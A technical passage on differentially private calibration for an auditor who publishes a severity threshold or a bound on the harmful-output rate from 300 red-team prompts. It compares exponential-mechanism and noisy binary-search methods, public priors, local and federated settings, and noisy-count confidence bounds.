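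The standard argument gives only an upper limit on the privacy loss, but the actual loss can also be very large. Suppose that 292 scores fall in the lowest bin and 8 in the highest. With the printed weights and ε = 1, the published threshold is below 1 in 97% of draws. Replacing one harmless output with a ninth output in the highest bin lowers that chance to about one in 8 million. A budget of 1 allows the two probabilities to differ by a factor of at most 2.7, but they differ by a factor of nearly 8 million. When the weights include the division by Δ, the probabilities are 99.0% and 98.3%.

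The coverage theorem still holds with the fix, because its proof already uses the error bound for weights that include the division. An auditor should divide by Δ and check that any software does the same. The sensitivity is the same for replacing a record as for adding or removing one, so the auditor can publish the size of the set, 300, without doubling the budget. The calculations below include the division unless they refer to the printed weights.

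### Where the published threshold lands

With 300 prompts, the published threshold often won't be close to the 292nd score, the target. After the division by Δ, each score above an edge adds 1 to the penalty, while each score below it adds (1 − q)/q, or 0.027. Moving from rank 292 to rank 300 therefore adds only 0.2 to the penalty and lowers an edge's weight by about 10%. As a result, the draw is close to uniform over the edges above the target, even where there are no scores.

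In the auditor's data, 6 scores lie above 0.5. If the other 294 are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the ordinary conformal threshold would be about 0.46. The private threshold at ε = 1 would be above 0.5 in about 97% of draws, and it would be almost equally likely to be any edge from 0.51 to 1. The coverage claim would remain true, but readers could learn very little from the published number about how severe the outputs were.

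### How many prompts the method needs

The formula can give a target level above 1, which no threshold can meet. With 100 bins and γ = 0.1, these are the smallest sets for which it stays at or below 1:

| Tolerated miss rate α | No privacy | ε = 2 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 112 | 213 | 416 |
| 5% | 19 | 241 | 460 | 898 |
| 1% | 99 | 1,388 | 2,666 | 5,222 |

A set of the minimum size is of little use, because the target is then its highest score. With 300 prompts, the auditor can get a guarantee at α = 10% and ε = 1, but not at α = 5%. At ε = 0.5 and α = 10%, the formula gives a target of rank 310, but the set has only 300 scores. With 100 bins, no choice of γ brings the target below rank 300. The auditor would have to cut the severity scale to seven bins to do that, and the target would still be rank 299.6.

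Angelopoulos and colleagues cap the level at 1 when the formula gives a higher value, but the penalty then divides by zero. Under the printed weights, any edge with a score above it has an infinite penalty, so the procedure always publishes an edge at or above the highest score. This preserves coverage but breaks the privacy guarantee. A reader who sees a threshold of 0.8 knows that no score in the set exceeds 0.8. Replacing one prompt with one that scores 0.9 would make that output impossible, so the procedure is not ε-differentially private for any finite ε.

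After division by Δ, the penalty at level 1 is the number of scores above the edge. This version is private, but it no longer guarantees 90% coverage. At ε = 0.5, the draw can fall up to 36.8 places below the top, so the proof supports coverage of only 0.99 × 264/301, or 86.8%.

In such cases, the safe release is 1, the top of the severity scale. No output can score above it, and publishing it reveals nothing about the prompts. The auditor can decide on this release in advance, since the target level depends only on n, ε, α, m and γ. But a threshold of 1 is uninformative, and it would be more honest to report that the set is too small for a threshold at the chosen privacy budget.

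### Why the published experiments look better

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the effect of privacy as "a mild decrease in efficiency". Their experiments use image classifiers, where the threshold decides which labels go into a set of plausible answers. In the largest experiment, they calibrated on 30,000 ImageNet images and tested on another 20,000. Coverage hardly changed as they varied the number of bins over three orders of magnitude, and it was not very sensitive to ε either.

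A second experiment used 5,000 images from the smaller CIFAR-10 collection, with ε = 8. Over 1,000 random splits, private calibration made the answer sets only slightly larger. Training the classifier privately had a larger effect, lowering its accuracy from 73% to 67%. A third experiment used 1,000 chest X-rays for calibration and had a median coverage of 90.4%.

These results don't carry over to a few hundred prompts, because the allowance for the random draw, counted in ranks, barely depends on the size of the set. An allowance of 20 ranks is negligible among 30,000 scores, but among 300 it takes up most of the 29 ranks above rank 271. The table gives the target from the formula for α = 0.1, with 100 bins and the best γ.

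| Calibration scores | ε | Target rank | Target level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 | 27,031 | 90.1% |
| 5,000 | 8 | 4,505 | 90.1% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 904 | 90.4% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 924 | 92.4% |
| 300 | 8 | 274 | 91.3% |
| 300 | 1 | 292 | 97.3% |

The paper doesn't give ε for the X-ray experiment, but a median coverage of 90.4% fits ε = 8 much better than ε = 1. At ε = 8, the auditor's 300 prompts would also lose only about three places, but an observer's odds about a prompt could grow by a factor of nearly 3,000.

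Angelopoulos and colleagues also proved an upper limit on coverage, to show that the threshold isn't much higher than it needs to be. For 30,000 scores and ε = 1, with 100 bins and γ = 0.1, the privacy term in that limit is 0.7 percentage points. For 300 scores it is more than 200 points, so the theorem doesn't rule out a threshold that covers everything.

Romanus and Molinari (2025), in *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction via Quantile Binary Search*, tested the method on smaller samples. They simulated a two-label classification problem, trained a private classifier on 60% of the data and used 24% for calibration. They set α = 0.1 and ε = 1 and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. With 240 calibration scores, coverage was 99.94% and the average answer set held 1.996 labels, so nearly every set contained both labels.

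Coverage was 97.6% with 480 calibration scores and 92.2% with 2,400. The answer sets also shrank, to 1.48 labels at 2,400 scores, though this was partly because the classifier was trained on more data. At ε = 0.1, even with 2,400 scores, coverage rounded to 100% and the sets again held almost every label. The auditor's 300 prompts fall between the 240 and 480 scores used in these simulations, so coverage would probably be well above 97% at ε = 1.

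### How much of the cost is unavoidable

A better algorithm could reduce this loss but not remove it. In the published version of their paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues note, citing Bun, Steinke and Ullman, that an error of order 1/(nε) in the quantile level is unavoidable under ε-differential privacy. In a set of n scores, this is an error of order 1/ε places in the ranking, however large n is.

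The worst-case rank error also grows with the number of possible scores. *Universal Private Estimators* (2021) gives a lower bound on it of order log(N)/ε when scores can take N values. The argument uses a simpler task, the interior-point problem, which is to name any value between the smallest and largest records in a dataset. A private method that finds a median to within t ranks solves this problem for a dataset of 2t records, so the known limits on the problem also limit the method's accuracy.

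These bounds leave out the constants, but a calculation with 100 versions of the score set, one for each edge, gives a minimum error for the auditor. In version j, the scores from rank 271 − t to rank 271 + t all equal edge j, the lower scores equal 0.01 and the higher scores equal 1. Any two versions differ in at most 2t + 1 records. Suppose a procedure chooses a threshold within t places of rank 271 with probability 99% on every version.

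The procedure must then publish edge j with probability at least 99% on version j. Changing 2t + 1 records can lower that probability by at most a factor of e^((2t+1)ε), so it must still publish edge j with probability at least 0.99·e^(−(2t+1)ε) on version 1. The 99 wrong edges can have a combined probability of at most 1% on version 1, so 2t + 1 is at least ln(9,801)/ε, or about 9.2/ε.

At ε = 1, any private procedure with this reliability must therefore allow an error of at least 5 places, and at ε = 0.5 at least 9. At ε = 0.1 the minimum is 46 places, but only 29 scores lie above rank 271, so no private algorithm can give the auditor a reliably accurate 90% threshold. The exponential mechanism allows for 18 places at ε = 1, so there is some room for improvement there.

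Adding the small term δ to the privacy definition weakens the lower bound. Imola, Boninsegna and colleagues (2025) report in *Differentially Private Quantiles with Smaller Error* that the logarithm becomes an iterated logarithm, the number of times one must take logarithms before the result falls to 1 or below. This number stays tiny even for enormous scales. However, the best algorithm they cite for such scales has an error that also grows with the square of log(1/δ), which is about 130 at δ = 0.00001. With 100 candidate thresholds, the logarithm is only 4.6, so the pure definition, without δ, is probably the better choice.

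### Using public knowledge

The exponential mechanism described so far gives all edges equal weight before it counts any scores. An auditor will often know that some edges are more plausible than others, for example from published tests of an earlier model. Amin, Dick and colleagues, in *Private Algorithms with Private Predictions*, use such knowledge by multiplying each edge's weight by a prior probability, which reflects how plausible the edge looked beforehand. The privacy guarantee holds for any prior that doesn't depend on the secret scores.

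With probability at least 1 − β, the rank error is then at most

(2/ε)·ln(1/(βΨ)),

where Ψ is the prior probability of the right answer. A uniform prior over 100 edges has Ψ = 0.01, which gives the familiar 18.4 places at β = 0.01 and ε = 1. A prior that puts half its weight on the right edge brings the error down to 10.6 places.

A confident but wrong prior can make the error much larger. To guard against this, Amin and colleagues mix the prior with a uniform one, which gets a small share λ of the weight. The error is then at most (2/ε)·ln(1/λ) places worse than with the uniform prior alone, which is 4.6 places for λ = 0.1 and ε = 1.

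Since the coverage guarantee has to hold even if the guess is bad, the auditor would need to add these 4.6 places to the target, moving it from rank 292 to about 297. Despite the higher target, the published threshold would usually be much more informative. Suppose earlier public results suggest a threshold of 0.6, and the auditor gives that edge 90% of the prior weight and spreads the rest evenly. With the evenly spread scores from before, the procedure still has at least 90% coverage, and it publishes 0.6 in at least 85% of draws, wherever the six high scores lie. Without the prior, it would publish an almost random edge between 0.51 and 1.

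The improvement is possible because the scores barely distinguish between the edges above the target, so even a little outside knowledge is enough to determine the choice. For a set of 300 prompts, this is probably the most useful refinement of the method. However, the guess must come from public information. If the auditor bases it on an earlier release from the same prompts, that release has its own privacy loss.

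### A smaller correction with stronger assumptions

Wu and colleagues use the exponential mechanism in a method that trains a model and sets its threshold on the same data. Ordinary split conformal prediction requires separate data for the two steps, because a model tends to do better on examples it was trained on. The auditor's model is already fixed, but the method could help a developer who wants to train and calibrate a filter on all 300 prompts instead of using 150 for each step.

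The method relies on private training. If the training procedure is private with budget ε₁ and a small δ, adding one example can't change the model's behaviour much, so the scores on training examples resemble the scores on new ones. To keep the miss rate on new examples near α, the developer sets the threshold for a lower miss rate of

e^(−ε₁)·(α − δ)

on the training examples. With α = 0.1, ε₁ = 0.5 and a negligible δ, this is 6.1%, which moves the target from rank 271 to rank 283. If the developer computes this threshold without privacy noise, the guaranteed coverage is 1 − α − e^(ε₁)/(n + 1), or 89.5% for 300 prompts.

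To publish the threshold privately, Wu and colleagues raise the target level by only 2/(nε), where ε is now the budget for the threshold alone. At ε = 1, this shifts the auditor's rank by two places, to 272 instead of 292. The effect on the published threshold is much smaller than one might expect from those ranks. With the same evenly spread scores and 100 edges, the threshold is still above 0.5 in more than 80% of draws.

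Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches at a total privacy budget of 0.1, split equally between training and choosing the threshold. In simulated data, both often picked a score near the maximum when the sample was small, so coverage was close to 100%. The newer method's coverage fell towards 90% at smaller sample sizes than the older method's. On nine real datasets, the newer method was generally closer to the 90% target. The older correction almost always returned the highest score on the smaller datasets, as expected from its formula, which raises the target rank by 368 places with 100 bins and a threshold budget of 0.05.

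The smaller correction has a less general coverage guarantee than the larger one, because its theorem needs two extra assumptions. The method computes a nominal miss rate for each edge from that edge's penalty. The first assumption is that this rate, averaged over the random draw, does not exceed the level set for the training examples. The second is that, at every edge, the true chance of a higher score does not exceed the nominal miss rate, apart from the adjustment for private training. Both must hold for every possible calibration set.

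The auditor needs no training adjustment, but in this setting independent draws generally violate the second assumption. Any set of 300 prompts can contain too few high scores by chance, which makes the nominal miss rate too low. Wu and colleagues leave finding conditions that users can verify to future work.

The first assumption can fail badly enough to break the guarantee. Suppose a grader gives only 0s and 1s, and 15% of outputs score 1. The only valid 90% threshold is then 1, since any lower threshold misses 15% of outputs. With 300 prompts, 100 edges, ε = 0.2 and the smaller correction, the published threshold is below 1 in about 85% of cases, and average coverage is about 87%, short of the promised 90%. With the larger correction, the target level at this budget is far above 1, so the auditor would know in advance to publish only the top of the scale.

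The privacy proof requires a list of candidate thresholds fixed in advance. Wu and colleagues suggest that candidates spaced by the ranks of the calibration scores would satisfy a related condition, but that list would depend on the confidential scores, so the proof would not cover it. An auditor who has to state a guarantee should use the larger correction.

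## Finding a private threshold by noisy binary search

Romanus and Molinari search for the threshold with a series of noisy counts, which avoids the exponential mechanism's near-random choice among high thresholds. Their method, Private Conformity via Quantile Search (P-COQS), published in a journal in 2026, gives much tighter thresholds on small sets, but its coverage guarantee is only approximate and the proof has gaps. Later work repairs the guarantee, but with a drawback whose size depends heavily on how finely the grader scores outputs.

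### Halving the scale

The auditor wants the 271st lowest of 300 scores. The auditor starts with the whole severity scale, counts the scores at or below the midpoint, 0.5, and adds random noise to the count. If the noisy count is at least 271, the threshold should lie at or below 0.5, so the auditor keeps the lower half of the scale. Otherwise the auditor keeps the upper half. The auditor repeats this on the remaining half, for N steps in all, and publishes a point from the final interval.

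Suppose again that 294 of the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The count at 0.5 is 294, so the search should move down. The count is 147 at 0.25 and about 220 at 0.375, so it should move up both times. Noise is unlikely to change these early decisions, since it would have to shift the count at 0.5 by more than 20 places to reverse the first one. Later midpoints have counts closer to the target. At 0.469 the count is about 275, and modest noise could send the search the wrong way, but the threshold would then be only a few places off.

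Replacing one prompt changes each count by at most 1, so Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ costs 1/(2σ²) in zCDP, the privacy measure with budget ρ. These costs add up, even though each midpoint depends on the earlier answers. To keep N counts within a total budget of ρ, the auditor needs

σ = √(N/(2ρ)).

Each halving therefore makes every count noisier. Romanus and Molinari give an example in which the search narrows the interval to 10⁻¹⁰, which takes 34 halvings of a scale from 0 to 1. The noise then has a standard deviation of 4.1 places at ρ = 1 and 13 places at ρ = 0.1.

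### How far the search can miss

A Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ lands more than τ from zero with probability at most 2·e^(−τ²/(2σ²)). Over N draws, the chance that any of them does so is at most N times as large. Setting that total equal to a small failure probability β and putting in the value of σ gives

τ = √((N/ρ) · ln(2N/β)).

With probability at least 1 − β, then, no count is off by more than τ. The search can only take a wrong turn at a midpoint whose true count is within τ of the target, so the threshold should end up within about τ places of the intended rank. Romanus and Molinari conclude that coverage is at least

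1 − α − τ/(n + 1)

and at most 1 − α + (τ + 1)/(n + 1).

For the auditor's 300 prompts, with 34 steps and β = 0.05, τ is 15.7 places at ρ = 1 and 49.5 places at ρ = 0.1. Coverage could therefore fall short of 90% by up to 5.2 points at ρ = 1 and 16.5 points at ρ = 0.1. The journal abstract describes the method as "marginally under-covering", which is fair for thousands of scores but not for 300 at ρ = 0.1, where the theorem guarantees only 73.5% coverage.

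### Gaps in the guarantee

Even those figures are too generous, because the coverage bound leaves out β. Romanus and Molinari treat β as the chance that the stated range of coverage is wrong. But coverage is already a probability over everything random in the procedure, including the noise, so the runs with unusually large noise must count against it. If the threshold covered nothing in those runs, coverage would be

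(1 − β)·(271 − τ)/301,

or 80.6% at ρ = 1 and 69.9% at ρ = 0.1. A smaller β helps a little. With β = 0.01, the guarantee at ρ = 1 is 83.4%.

The number of steps, N, should be calculated with a base-2 logarithm because each step halves the interval. For 3,000 scores, with ρ = 0.1 and β = 0.01, Romanus and Molinari give a shortfall of 1.5 points. That figure matches a search of 24 steps, which is the natural logarithm of 10¹⁰ rounded up. The base-2 logarithm gives 34 steps and a shortfall of 1.8 points. A mistake like this could also weaken the privacy guarantee. If an auditor set the noise for 24 steps but let the search run until the interval was narrower than 10⁻¹⁰, the search would use 1.4 times the privacy budget. The auditor should fix N in advance and stop after exactly N counts, since each extra count adds ρ/N to the privacy loss.

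The most serious gap concerns tied scores. P-COQS adapts a search from *Instance-optimal Mean Estimation Under Differential Privacy* (Huang, Liang and Yi, 2021), where it was used to decide where to clip extreme values before averaging. *Near-Optimal Private Tests for Simple and MLR Hypotheses* (Chen, Pasupathy and Awan, 2026) shows that the original guarantee on the rank error is wrong, because the search does not limit how many scores share its final interval. The corrected version requires each of the 2^N possible final intervals to contain at most one score.

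Scores that vary continuously would almost always meet this condition. Halving the scale 34 times gives about 17 billion intervals, and the chance that at least two of 300 scores drawn uniformly at random share an interval is about 3 in a million. But a grader that scores in steps of 0.01 has only 101 possible scores, so some of the 300 must be tied however many times the auditor halves the scale.

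Ties can cause a large loss of coverage. Suppose a third of all outputs score exactly 1. The true count at every midpoint is about 200, far below 271, so the auditor keeps the upper half each time. The final interval ends at 1, and its midpoint is just below 1. If the auditor publishes that midpoint, as in Chen and colleagues' version of the search, coverage is about 67%, although the theorem guarantees at least 84.8% at ρ = 1. Publishing the upper end of the interval instead would cover every output.

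### Restoring the guarantee

Cho and Awan (2026), in *Beyond Data Splitting*, repair the search by aiming higher and publishing the upper end of the final interval. Let r be the rank that the threshold must reach. The auditor now moves the upper end down to a midpoint only if the noisy count there is at least r + τ, where

τ = σ·Φ⁻¹(1 − β/N) − 1

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This τ is smaller than the earlier one because it guards only against noise that makes a count too high. Noise in the other direction raises the threshold, which can't harm coverage. (Cho and Awan add a second margin for models trained on the calibration data, but the auditor's model is already fixed.)

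The upper end starts at 1, where the count is 300. It can move to a midpoint with fewer than r scores at or below it only if the noise is at least τ + 1, which has probability at most β/N at each step. Over N steps, the chance of any such mistake is at most β, so with probability at least 1 − β, at least r scores lie at or below the published threshold. Ties don't affect this result, because the argument uses the count at the published threshold itself.

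If r is the ordinary conformal rank for a miss rate of α′, coverage is at least (1 − β)(1 − α′). For 90% coverage with β = 0.01, the auditor needs 1 − α′ = 90.9%, so r = 274. The last column of the table shows r + τ, which the auditor compares with each noisy count.

| Steps N | ρ | Noise on each count (standard deviation) | Shortfall allowed by the original theorem, β = 0.05 | Target rank for guaranteed 90% coverage, β = 0.01 |
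|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 1 | 4.1 places | 5.2 points | 287 |
| 34 | 0.5 | 5.8 places | 7.4 points | 293 |
| 34 | 0.1 | 13.0 places | 16.5 points | 318 |
| 7 | 1 | 1.9 places | 2.1 points | 279 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 2.6 places | 3.0 points | 281 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 5.9 places | 6.6 points | 291 |

With 34 steps and ρ = 0.1, the target is above 300, and no other choice of β brings it below 300. The guarantee still holds, but only because the noisy counts rarely reach the target and the search keeps moving up. In the auditor's data, the published threshold would be above 0.5 in about 97% of runs and above 0.87 in at least 80%.

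Seven search steps are enough if the grader scores in increments of 0.01, because seven halvings leave an interval narrower than 0.01, which contains at most one possible score. The target at ρ = 0.1 then falls to 291. If only the six highest scores are above 0.5, the threshold is at or below 0.5 in about 71% of runs. If the grader gives more decimal places, the auditor can round each score up to the next hundredth before the search. This raises the threshold by less than 0.01, and the extra decimals probably mean very little.

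### Comparison with the exponential mechanism

A fair comparison with the exponential mechanism at ε = 1 requires ρ = 0.5, by the conversion ρ = ε²/2. With seven steps, the search's target rank is then 281 instead of 292. On the evenly spread scores, the search publishes a threshold between 0.46 and 0.50 in nearly every run, while the exponential mechanism's threshold is nearly always above 0.5. Both methods guarantee 90% coverage.

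The lower target explains only part of this difference. The search stops at the lowest point that passes its tests, so a wide gap above the target doesn't affect it the way it affects the exponential mechanism.

*PLAN* (2023), which uses private quantiles to estimate averages, reports the opposite result. Its theory relies on binary search because the exponential mechanism's error can be large on unfavourable data, but its experiments use the exponential mechanism because it was more robust in practice. The auditor's data are unfavourable in this way because high scores are sparse. Auditors with a different spread of scores should simulate both methods on public or invented data before choosing.

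The search also provides weaker privacy. Under the exponential mechanism at ε = 1, the privacy loss never exceeds 1. Under the search at ρ = 0.5, the worst-case privacy loss from releasing all seven noisy counts can exceed 1 in about 31% of runs and 2 in about 7%. Publishing only the threshold reveals less, but the loss is still not capped at 1. If the auditor requires pure differential privacy and uses Laplace noise for the counts, τ rises to 40 places at ε = 1, and the target becomes 314. For 300 prompts, the search is therefore the better method only if the auditor accepts zCDP.

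### Coverage and set sizes in experiments

Romanus and Molinari compared P-COQS, without the later repair, with the exponential mechanism in the simulated two-label problem described earlier. The results below are for an ordinary classifier, which is closer to the auditor's fixed model than a privately trained one is. The target was 90% coverage, the nominal budget was 1, and each row averages 1,000 runs.

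| Calibration scores | Coverage, exponential mechanism | Coverage, P-COQS | Labels per set, exponential mechanism | Labels per set, P-COQS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 97.9% | 90.4% | 1.73 | 1.37 |
| 120 | 99.7% | 90.5% | 1.86 | 1.22 |
| 240 | 99.8% | 90.2% | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| 480 | 98.4% | 90.3% | 1.63 | 1.19 |
| 2,400 | 92.3% | 90.1% | 1.25 | 1.18 |

With 240 scores, close to the auditor's 300, P-COQS achieved coverage within a fraction of a point of the target. Most of its answer sets contained a single label, whereas the exponential mechanism gave both labels nine times out of ten. The theorem's allowance of several points is evidently pessimistic for data like these, where scores are continuous and errors in the two directions roughly cancel.

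Coverage varied widely around these averages from run to run. With 240 scores, the standard deviation of P-COQS's coverage was 3.2 points. Sampling error in the calibration set and the 160 test examples would by itself produce about 3.1 points, so the privacy noise added little. With only 24 scores, the standard deviation was 10 points. When the classifier was also trained privately, average coverage with 24 scores fell to 85.3%.

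The comparison at small budgets is less reliable. With 2,400 scores and a nominal budget of 0.1, P-COQS kept its coverage at 90.1%, while the exponential mechanism covered nearly everything. Romanus and Molinari give both methods the same ε, citing Bun and Steinke's result that a pure budget of ε is equivalent to two-parameter zCDP with parameters ε and 0. That equivalence doesn't apply to Gaussian noise, which satisfies zCDP only when the second parameter, ρ, is positive. The correct match for ε = 0.1 is ρ = 0.005.

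The reported spread suggests that P-COQS was run with ρ equal to ε. At a nominal budget of 0.1, the standard deviation of coverage was 1.0 points, barely more than sampling error. With ρ = 0.005 and 34 steps, the noise on each count would have a standard deviation of 58 places, or 2.4 points of coverage, which should have visibly widened the spread. With ρ = 0.1 it would be 13 places, which fits much better. If ρ was set equal to ε, P-COQS had 20 times the zCDP budget of the exponential mechanism at ε = 0.1 and twice the budget at ε = 1, while above ε = 2 the mismatch favours the exponential mechanism. The advantage of P-COQS at ε = 1 would probably survive a correction, since halving ρ increases the noise by only about 40%.

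Romanus and Molinari also ran P-COQS on the three image collections that Angelopoulos and colleagues used, and it produced smaller answer sets than the exponential mechanism. Its coverage was slightly low on ImageNet and, when the classifier was privately trained, on CIFAR-10. Small shortfalls like these are expected because P-COQS aims at the exact rank.

Cho and Awan measured how much the extra margin that guards against such shortfalls enlarges prediction sets. They trained a classifier on 13,671 images of blood cells and reused the same images for calibration, with a total privacy budget of ε = 0.5 and a small δ. Without the margin, coverage was 89.8% and the average set held 1.63 labels. With it, coverage was 91.2% and the average set held 1.75. A method in the style of P-COQS, which splits the data between training and calibration, reached 90.0% coverage with an average of 2.10 labels.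 On California house prices, where the output is an interval, the margin widened the average interval by about 9% at the same budget, which made it wider than the one from split data.

There are enough images to allow this margin. An extra 1.4 points of coverage is about 190 places in a ranking of 13,671 scores, while the auditor has only 29 places above rank 271.

For a developer who trains and calibrates a filter on the same prompts, Cho and Awan show that private training alone can't support the full guarantee. If the combined procedure has budget ε and δ and would reach coverage 1 − α when the new example is included in the training data, its coverage on a genuinely new example is at least

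1 − δ − e^ε·α

for small α. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, this is 83.5%. They also construct a case in which coverage falls almost to this limit, using a predictor that depends on whether the exact test example was in the training data. To get back to 90%, the developer needs further assumptions about how little each example changes the trained model and its scores.

### Prompts held by several parties

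The search requires someone to see all the scores and add the noise. Red-team contributors may not trust any auditor with that access, or several organisations may want to pool their results without showing one another their prompts.

Under local differential privacy, each contributor randomises their own answer before sending it. The binary search suits this because every step is a yes-or-no question about whether the contributor's score is at or below the current midpoint. At ε = 1, a contributor gives the true answer with probability 73% and the opposite answer otherwise, and the auditor corrects the total for the known rate of false answers.

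This greatly reduces accuracy. Suppose 300 contributors hold one prompt each and are split into seven groups, one for each question. About 43 people then answer each question, and the estimated share of scores below the midpoint has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, which is too large to reliably distinguish 90% from 75%. To reduce the standard deviation to one point, the auditor would need about 10,000 contributors for each question, or 70,000 in all. Huang and colleagues note that for several basic problems the best local methods are less accurate than central ones by a factor of √n, which is about 17 for 300 prompts.

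*Locally Private Mean Estimation* (2018) describes such a search and warns that it may need arbitrarily many rounds if many scores lie extremely close to the threshold on both sides. Each extra round uses more contributors or more of their privacy budget. A coarse scale, such as steps of 0.01, caps the number of rounds.

*Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (Penso, Mahpud et al., 2025) proposes two local methods for classifiers. In the first, users send their inputs openly and randomise only the label, which would be useless for red teaming because the input is the secret prompt. In the second, users compute their own scores and send noisy answers to the queries of a binary search. Contributors to an audit could do the same, but each would need access to the model and the grader, and the auditor would have to trust them to report honestly.

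Pooling between a few organisations, often called federated calibration, requires a much smaller margin. Suppose five auditors hold 60 prompts each, and each adds its own Gaussian noise to its count before sharing it. The total noise has five times the variance of the noise in a single auditor's count. At ρ = 0.5 with seven steps, the target for guaranteed 90% coverage rises from rank 281 to rank 291, the same as for one auditor at ρ = 0.1. If each auditor held 300 prompts instead, the margin would still be about 17 places, but in a ranking of 1,500 scores. Pooling is therefore worthwhile when each partner contributes many prompts, provided that the combined prompts are still exchangeable with the next one.

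Other methods handle prompts that arrive one at a time. *Online Differentially Private Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a private method that passes through the data once. *Online Locally Differentially Private Conformal Prediction via Binary Inquiries* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents a local version in which users send randomised yes-or-no answers and the system stores only a fixed amount of information. The first method guarantees coverage in the long run, averaged over a changing series of thresholds, but an auditor who publishes one threshold needs a different guarantee.

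Long-run coverage also means little after 300 prompts. Without privacy noise, a standard online rule with step size η raises the threshold by η(1 − α) whenever a score exceeds it and lowers it by ηα otherwise. The average miss rate therefore differs from α by the net change in the threshold divided by the product of η and the number of prompts. With η = 0.05 and 300 prompts, the difference can be as large as 7 percentage points. A larger η reduces this difference but makes the threshold fluctuate more. Local privacy adds to the fluctuation because at ε = 1 a randomised answer, after correction, has about eleven times the variance of a true one.

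## Releasing a noisy count and an exact bound on the rate

An auditor with one fixed model and one fixed severity cut-off can count the harmful outputs, add noise to the count once, publish the result and compute the rate bound r from it, without searching for a threshold. This loses much less accuracy than a private threshold does. At ε = 1, the exponential mechanism must target a score 21 places higher in the ranking of 300, while a noisy count of 6 gives a rate bound of about 4.1%, compared with 3.9% for an exact count of 6.

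### A simple bound from a noisy count

Since the count is a whole number, the noise can be one too. *Universally Utility-Maximizing Privacy Mechanisms* (2008) studies geometric noise, a whole-number version of Laplace noise. With b = e^−ε, the noise equals z with probability

(1 − b)/(1 + b) · b^|z|.

At ε = 1, the noise is 0 in 46% of draws and 1 or −1 in another 34%. The published count is ε-differentially private, as it would be with Laplace noise.

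Negative noise is dangerous for a safety claim because it lowers the count of harmful outputs. At ε = 1, the noise falls below −4 in only 0.5% of draws, so the auditor can be at least 99% confident that the true count is no more than the noisy count plus 4. This step uses 1 percentage point of the 5% error that a 95% bound allows. The auditor then applies the Clopper–Pearson method to the raised count with the remaining 4%.

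A noisy count of 6 is raised to 10, which gives a bound of 5.7%. A noisy count of 0 is raised to 4, which gives a bound of 3.1%, compared with 1.0% when a test finds no harmful outputs and no noise is added.

Karwa and Vadhan (2017), in *Finite Sample Differentially Private Confidence Intervals*, recommend this kind of construction when the exact calculation is difficult. They widen the ordinary interval by the likely size of the noise, because they prefer an interval that may be too wide to a narrow one that misses the truth. They also want the guarantee to hold at every sample size, not only in the limit of large samples, which is necessary for a safety bound from a few hundred prompts.

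The construction also gives a general idea of what privacy costs. Let β be the share of the error set aside for noise. Laplace noise falls below −t with probability ½·e^(−εt), and setting this equal to β gives

t = ln(1/(2β))/ε.

The auditor has to assume the test produced t more failures than the noisy count shows. For β = 1%, t is 7.8 at ε = 0.5, 3.9 at ε = 1 and 1.3 at ε = 3. These values don't depend on the number of prompts.

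The simple bound is looser than necessary because it guards against unlucky noise and an unlucky sample separately, although the two rarely happen together. Splitting the allowed error differently tightens the bound a little. Raising the count by 2 instead of 4 allows a 3.6% chance of error from the noise and 1.4% from sampling, and lowers the bound for a noisy count of 0 from 3.1% to 2.6%. The auditor must choose the split before drawing the noise.

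### One calculation for both kinds of error

A better method treats the sample and the noise together. Suppose the auditor publishes a noisy count K. For each candidate rate θ, the auditor computes the probability that 300 fresh prompts and fresh noise would give a noisy count of K or less:

p(θ) = Σ C(n, j) · θ^j · (1 − θ)^(n − j) · Pr[noise ≤ K − j], summing over j = 0 to n.

The bound is the rate at which p(θ) equals 5%. Without noise, the last factor is 1 for counts up to K and 0 above it, and the formula reduces to Clopper–Pearson. For K = 6 and ε = 1, the bound is 4.1%, compared with 5.7% from the simple construction.

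For K = 0 the sum has a short form. The noise can cancel j failures only if it is −j or lower, which has probability b^j/(1 + b), and the binomial theorem then gives

p(θ) = (1 − θ(1 − b))^n / (1 + b).

The numerator is the probability that a test comes back clean when the auditor notices each harmful output only with probability 1 − b. At ε = 1, this detection probability is 63%, so a noisy count of 0 is somewhat like a clean result from an auditor who misses 37% of harmful outputs. The bound is 1.4%, compared with 3.1% for the simple construction.

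These figures take the noisy count as given. If the true count is 6, the noisy count lies between 3 and 9 in 97% of releases, and the bound then lies between 2.8% and 5.3%. This variation is the main drawback of privacy at ε = 1. A reader might see a bound of 5.3% for a model whose bound would have been 3.9% without noise.

### Why no private method can do much better

Awan and Slavković (2019), in *Differentially Private Inference for Binomial Data*, proved that a calculation very close to this one is the best possible. They started with tests. Take the claim that the harmful-output rate is at least 5%, and let ψ(x) be the probability that a test rejects this claim when the true count is x. A good test rejects often when the count is low and seldom when it is high. Privacy limits how steeply ψ can fall, because one extra harmful output may change the probability of either verdict by at most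 a factor of e^ε:

ψ(x − 1) ≤ e^ε · ψ(x) and 1 − ψ(x) ≤ e^ε · (1 − ψ(x − 1)).

The best test's probability of rejecting the claim falls as fast as these limits allow with each increase in the count. Awan and Slavković showed that an auditor can run this test by adding truncated-uniform-Laplace (Tulap) noise to the count and rejecting the claim when the result is low enough. Under pure differential privacy, Tulap noise is geometric noise plus a uniform draw between −½ and ½.

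The uniform part of the noise makes the error rate exactly 5%, which whole-number counts alone usually can't do. Rounding a Tulap count to the nearest whole number gives the geometric version. The bound for a rounded count of 6 equals the Tulap bound for 6.5, the worst value that rounds to 6. A Tulap count of exactly 6.0 gives a bound of 3.9%. The auditor gives up very little by publishing whole numbers, which are easier to explain.

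The p-value for the claim "the rate is at least θ" is the probability p(θ) from before, with Tulap noise in place of geometric noise. A small p-value is evidence that the true rate is lower than θ. For a whole-number count of 6 at ε = 1, the p-value for a rate of 5% or more is 1.2%, compared with 0.7% without noise. The interval from 0 to r consists of the rates with p-values of at least 5%.

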